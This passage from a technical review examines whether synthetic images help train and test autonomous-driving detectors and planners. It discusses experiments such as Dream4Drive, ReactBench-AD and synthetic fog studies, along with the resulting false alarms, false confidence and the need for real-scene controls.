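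The researchers acknowledge that some images show deformed or misplaced objects and cars driving in the wrong direction. They labelled a deformed car whenever a person could still recognise it. A detector that only draws boxes doesn't need a car's heading, which may be why these errors did not cancel the gains, but the researchers did not train a detector without the faulty images for comparison. Synthetic images also helped only when combined with real ones. In fog and snow, Faster R-CNN improved as the synthetic share of the training set rose to 80%, but its scores dropped sharply when all the training images were synthetic.

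### Dream4Drive and the question of equal training

A detector can also improve because it trained for longer, rather than because of the synthetic images. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this explains much of the improvement reported in earlier papers on driving generators. In those papers, researchers usually trained a detector on synthetic images and then on real ones, and compared it with a detector trained only on real images for half as many epochs (passes through the training data).

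Adding images from a generator called SubjectDrive did not improve a detector on nuScenes when the number of training epochs was held equal. Trained only on real images, the detector reached an mAP of 34.5, which rose to 38.4 with twice the epochs. With the synthetic images and twice the epochs, it reached 38.1.

Zeng and colleagues built their own system, Dream4Drive, to add new objects to recorded drives instead of redrawing the existing layout. It estimates depth, surface direction and edges from the real video, then places a 3D model, such as a bus, at chosen coordinates and renders it for every camera. A video diffusion model turns these inputs into footage with suitable light, shadows and reflections. For the main experiment, they put ten kinds of object into seven scenes and took six frames from each clip. They added the resulting 420 images to 28,130 real ones.

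At low resolution, the added images raised mAP from 34.5 to 36.1 after normal training and from 38.4 to 38.7 after doubled training. At higher resolution, the researchers also tested a cruder version that pasted the same 3D objects onto the video without shadows or reflections:

| Training length | Real images only | With pasted objects | With Dream4Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
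| Doubled | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Tripled | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

After normal training, the pasted objects accounted for 4.0 of the 4.6 points gained, so most of the benefit came from having correctly labelled objects in new places. After three times as much training, they added nothing, while Dream4Drive's more realistic objects still added 1.4 points. Realism seems to matter more once a detector has learned most of what it can from the real images. Repeating the experiment with other sets of scenes changed mAP by at most 0.2 points, so the 1.4 points are probably a real effect, but the 0.3 points at low resolution could be chance.

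Increasing the number of scenes from 7 to 35 lowered mAP from 40.7 to 39.7 after normal training. Zeng and colleagues suggest that too many unusual images dilute the ordinary ones. However, 35 scenes would supply only about 7% of the training images if each scene contributed as many as before, so dilution may not be the whole explanation. Poorly placed objects in the additional scenes could also have contributed. Adding rainy and night-time versions of the original 420 images raised mAP slightly, to 41.2.

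The researchers write that they cannot yet automatically keep inserted objects on drivable ground and clear of other road users. In the main experiment, a language model that can interpret video looked for scenes with a clear, straight path and proposed a starting position, and a person then checked each of the seven scenes. The results therefore show what well-placed objects contribute, but they don't measure the harm from badly placed ones, such as a bus driving through a hedge.

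Redrawn layouts can still be useful when the real training set lacks the relevant scenes. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026), a detector trained on real images from other areas scored 40.0 in a target region. Adding synthetic scenes, including copies of drives in that region, raised the score to 51.0, slightly above the 48.8 from training only on real images of the region. Part of the gain may come from the larger training set.

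### Varying realism on purpose

The cleanest test of whether realism matters is to change it while keeping the rest of the training the same. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* compared its own synthetic fog with that of an older dataset, Multifog KITTI. Twenty-two people judged 20 pairs of images and preferred the new fog 93% of the time. But detectors trained on the two kinds of fog and then fine-tuned on real fog scored 27.2 and 27.9, a difference well within the variation between runs. Without synthetic fog, the score was 25.5.

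People saw the complete images, in which the older fog had unnatural colours and sometimes left distant areas clear. For the detector test, however, the researchers gave both kinds of fog the same depth estimates, so mainly colour and brightness differed. The result suggests that a detector can ignore a slight tint, but the test didn't include fog of the wrong density at each distance.

Synthetic fog was also no substitute for real fog. Detectors trained on synthetic fog, without fine-tuning on real fog, scored 5.9 and 6.3 on real foggy images, lower than the 6.5 scored by a detector trained only on clear-weather images.

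Faults on the objects themselves may matter more than faults elsewhere in the image. *Automated Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation for Underwater Litter Detection* (2026) describes a similar comparison outside driving. DALL-E produced litter with realistic size, texture and corrosion. In every test domain, adding this litter to some real images helped a detector much more than adding pasted litter or litter from Stable Diffusion. DALL-E's images had a poor FID because the model also altered the surroundings, but the detector only had to find the litter.

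There is less evidence on spatial coherence. In *Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection* (2025), plain cut-outs gave worse training results than either randomly placed objects with correct perspective and lighting or objects that a diffusion model had blended into a suitable background. The researchers call their findings on when context and realism help "mixed". For road scenes, *ClimaOoD* (2025) reports that random placement produces implausible positions and sizes, and that a simple geometric rule improves them. No study seems to have compared a driving model trained on correctly placed objects with one trained on the same objects floating or at the wrong size.

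### Exact positions with crude pedestrians

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite combination, accurate geometry with imperfect appearance. The researchers inserted 3D pedestrians and cars into real driving images, directly in the car's path. They used lidar measurements to find the height of the road under each object, and the camera's calibration to set the object's size in the picture. The objects have a contact shadow but no long shadow from the sun, and the researchers concede that they are not fully photorealistic.

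They used such images to fine-tune ReCogDrive, a model that plans a car's path from a camera image. For each scene they calculated a correct response, which follows the recorded path but brakes at a constant rate:

*a* = *v*² / (2*s*), up to a limit of 8 m/s²

Here *v* is the car's speed and *s* is the distance to a point 1 m before the object. At 30 km/h, with a pedestrian 8.3 m ahead, the car must brake at about 4.7 m/s².

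A model trained this way could learn to brake whenever it detects traces of editing. The researchers therefore added an equal number of edited images in which the object stood outside the car's path and the correct response was to drive on. They also included unedited images. They left the part of the network that interprets images unchanged, so crude pedestrians could not worsen its recognition of people, as they may have done for the detectors trained on WEDGE.

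Before the fine-tuning, showing the model the inserted object raised the share of safe plans by only 0.5 percentage points. Afterwards, it raised the share by 41.4 points, and by 28.1 points for animals, which the training images had not included. Theodoridis and colleagues also used 308 real images with a nearly stationary vehicle 5 to 15 m ahead, and changed only the speed they gave the model. The share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. The model's score for ordinary driving hardly changed, from 86.2 to 86.0.

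The last test used unedited pictures, so the model cannot have been braking for editing traces in that test. The response it learned from the training images carried over to real scenes. This is good evidence that training can work despite visual flaws when positions and labels are right, at least for a model that already recognises the hazard.

### False alarms and false confidence

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies and describes two ways a simulated test can mislead. A false alarm is a simulated failure that would not occur in reality, and it leads engineers to investigate a fault that lies in the simulator. False confidence arises when the simulation is easier than reality and fails to expose a real fault.

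Suppose engineers test a driving system on 100 synthetic scenes and it fails in 20. They trace 8 of these failures to image errors, such as a hovering pedestrian or a kerb that runs across the lane. The other 12 may be faults in the driving system, but the engineers still have to reproduce them by other means.

A driving system that fails on a flawed image might have failed without the flaw. Engineers should correct the flaw, run the scene again, and attribute the failure to the flaw only if the failure disappears.

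The 80 passed scenes need checking too. Suppose that 10 of them didn't test what the engineers intended because the generator left out the hazard or made it much too easy to see. That leaves 82 valid scenes, including 12 failures, for a failure rate of about 15%. An engineer who checked only the failures for image errors would report 12 out of 100, which makes the system look safer. If 30 of the passed scenes were faulty, the rate would be 12 out of 62, or 19%, close to the original 20%.

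Some of the failures in Baresi and colleagues' repainted simulator may likewise be false alarms.

An image can also contradict the data used to score the car. In *A Diffusion Model for Generating Safety-Critical Rural Driving Video Data*, Qin, Li and Liang (2025) staged six kinds of near-crash in the CARLA simulator and turned them into realistic footage with a video model. They propose this footage for safety evaluation, but report that the video of one junction with traffic lights did not strictly follow the road map they had supplied. A program that scored a car against that map could penalize it for staying in the lane shown in the video.

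### Real scenes as a control

The most direct check is to run the same system on matching real and synthetic scenes. Zeng and colleagues did this with Dream4Drive by generating a copy of the whole nuScenes validation set. A detector with an mAP of 36.1 on the real images scored 24.4 on the copies. The generator nevertheless had an FID of 5.80, the best in their comparison. A developer who tested only on the copies would underestimate the detector's mAP by about a third.

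Theodoridis and colleagues tested six driving models on a different kind of pair. Each edited scene differs from its original only in the pixels of the inserted object and its shadow, so any meaningful change in the planned path comes from that object. The models reacted weakly. Even in the most favourable case, with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead of the car, the best model planned an unsafe path in 62% of scenes.

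The models might have ignored the objects because they looked artificial. The researchers checked this in two ways:

- An ordinary object detector found the inserted object in 99.3% of the images where it was visible to the front camera.
- Three of the models also failed with real stationary vehicles. Only 6% to 7% of their plans were safe. When they had 1.5 seconds to react, at most 1% were safe, although moderate braking would have been enough.

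Two other models write down their reasoning before they plan. They usually mentioned the inserted pedestrian and the need to slow down or stop, but then planned too little braking. These checks make image errors an unlikely explanation for most of the failures. They don't rule out image errors in every case, because the real scenes contained only vehicles, and one network detecting a pedestrian doesn't prove that another can. MovSafeBench has no control condition with real hazards.

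In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), 100 people gave simulated lane images an average naturalness rating of 3.89 and real ones 3.98. These similar ratings are limited evidence that a driving system will treat the images alike, because it may react to different parts of the two kinds of image.

*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) compares how driving programs process real and synthetic images. The researchers took 96 photographs from the KITTI driving dataset and had ten generators make a synthetic counterpart of each. Three programs processed both versions. One estimates the steering angle, and the other two mark the drivable area and the lane lines. For each image, the researchers searched for a small change to the pixels that would shift the program's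 output by a set amount. The locations of the changed pixels indicate which parts of the image the output depends on.

In 426 of 2,880 comparisons, the synthetic image ranked well on appearance and output, but the program relied on different parts of the image than it did in the photograph. For example, a steering program might calculate the same angle from the sky instead of the lane markings. The number of cases depends on where the researchers set the cut-offs, so it is not an error rate. The method is also noisy, and a second way of finding the important pixels ranked the generators differently for two of the three programs.

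Judging generated images by appearance can also mislead. The generator whose images came closest to their targets produced drivable areas that overlapped those from the real photographs by 0.38 on average, while a generator that the researchers classed as a visual failure reached 0.58.

Comparisons with physical driving are rarer. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares software simulation, two set-ups that combine real and virtual elements, and real-world tests, and identifies conditions under which failures in one do not occur in another. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 reported more than one kind of measure, such as the match between sensor images and the car's behaviour. Even those 61 do not establish which visual differences change a test's result.

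### When there is no real scene to compare

Some developers and researchers think visual realism matters less than accuracy in whatever the task requires. The fog comparison and the ReCogDrive experiment support this view for training. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, similarly judge a simulation's fidelity by its purpose, so an environment may be good enough for testing planning but not perception.

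The opposing argument is that without real data, nobody can know which inaccuracies are harmless. Theodoridis and colleagues could check their results because stationary vehicles are common, but they could not have done the same for tornadoes. Appearance is also much of the hazard in a hurricane, because spray, darkness and flying debris determine whether the camera can make out the car ahead. The case for tolerating visual flaws is therefore weakest for the conditions developers most want to generate.

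Regulators face the same problem. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) let manufacturers submit simulation results if they show that their simulation tools are credible for that use, partly by validating them against physical tests. Manufacturers can run physical tests in rain or with a stationary car, but they can hardly run one with a tornado.

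Developers can still validate some parts of a scene separately, by comparing synthetic heavy rain with real heavy rain, and a synthetic fallen tree with a real one in clear weather. But this leaves the combination untested, and a tree that a camera easily detects in sunshine may be hidden by spray. A failure in a synthetic hurricane at least gives engineers something specific to investigate, but a pass is much weaker evidence because the real storm may be harder to see through than the generated one.
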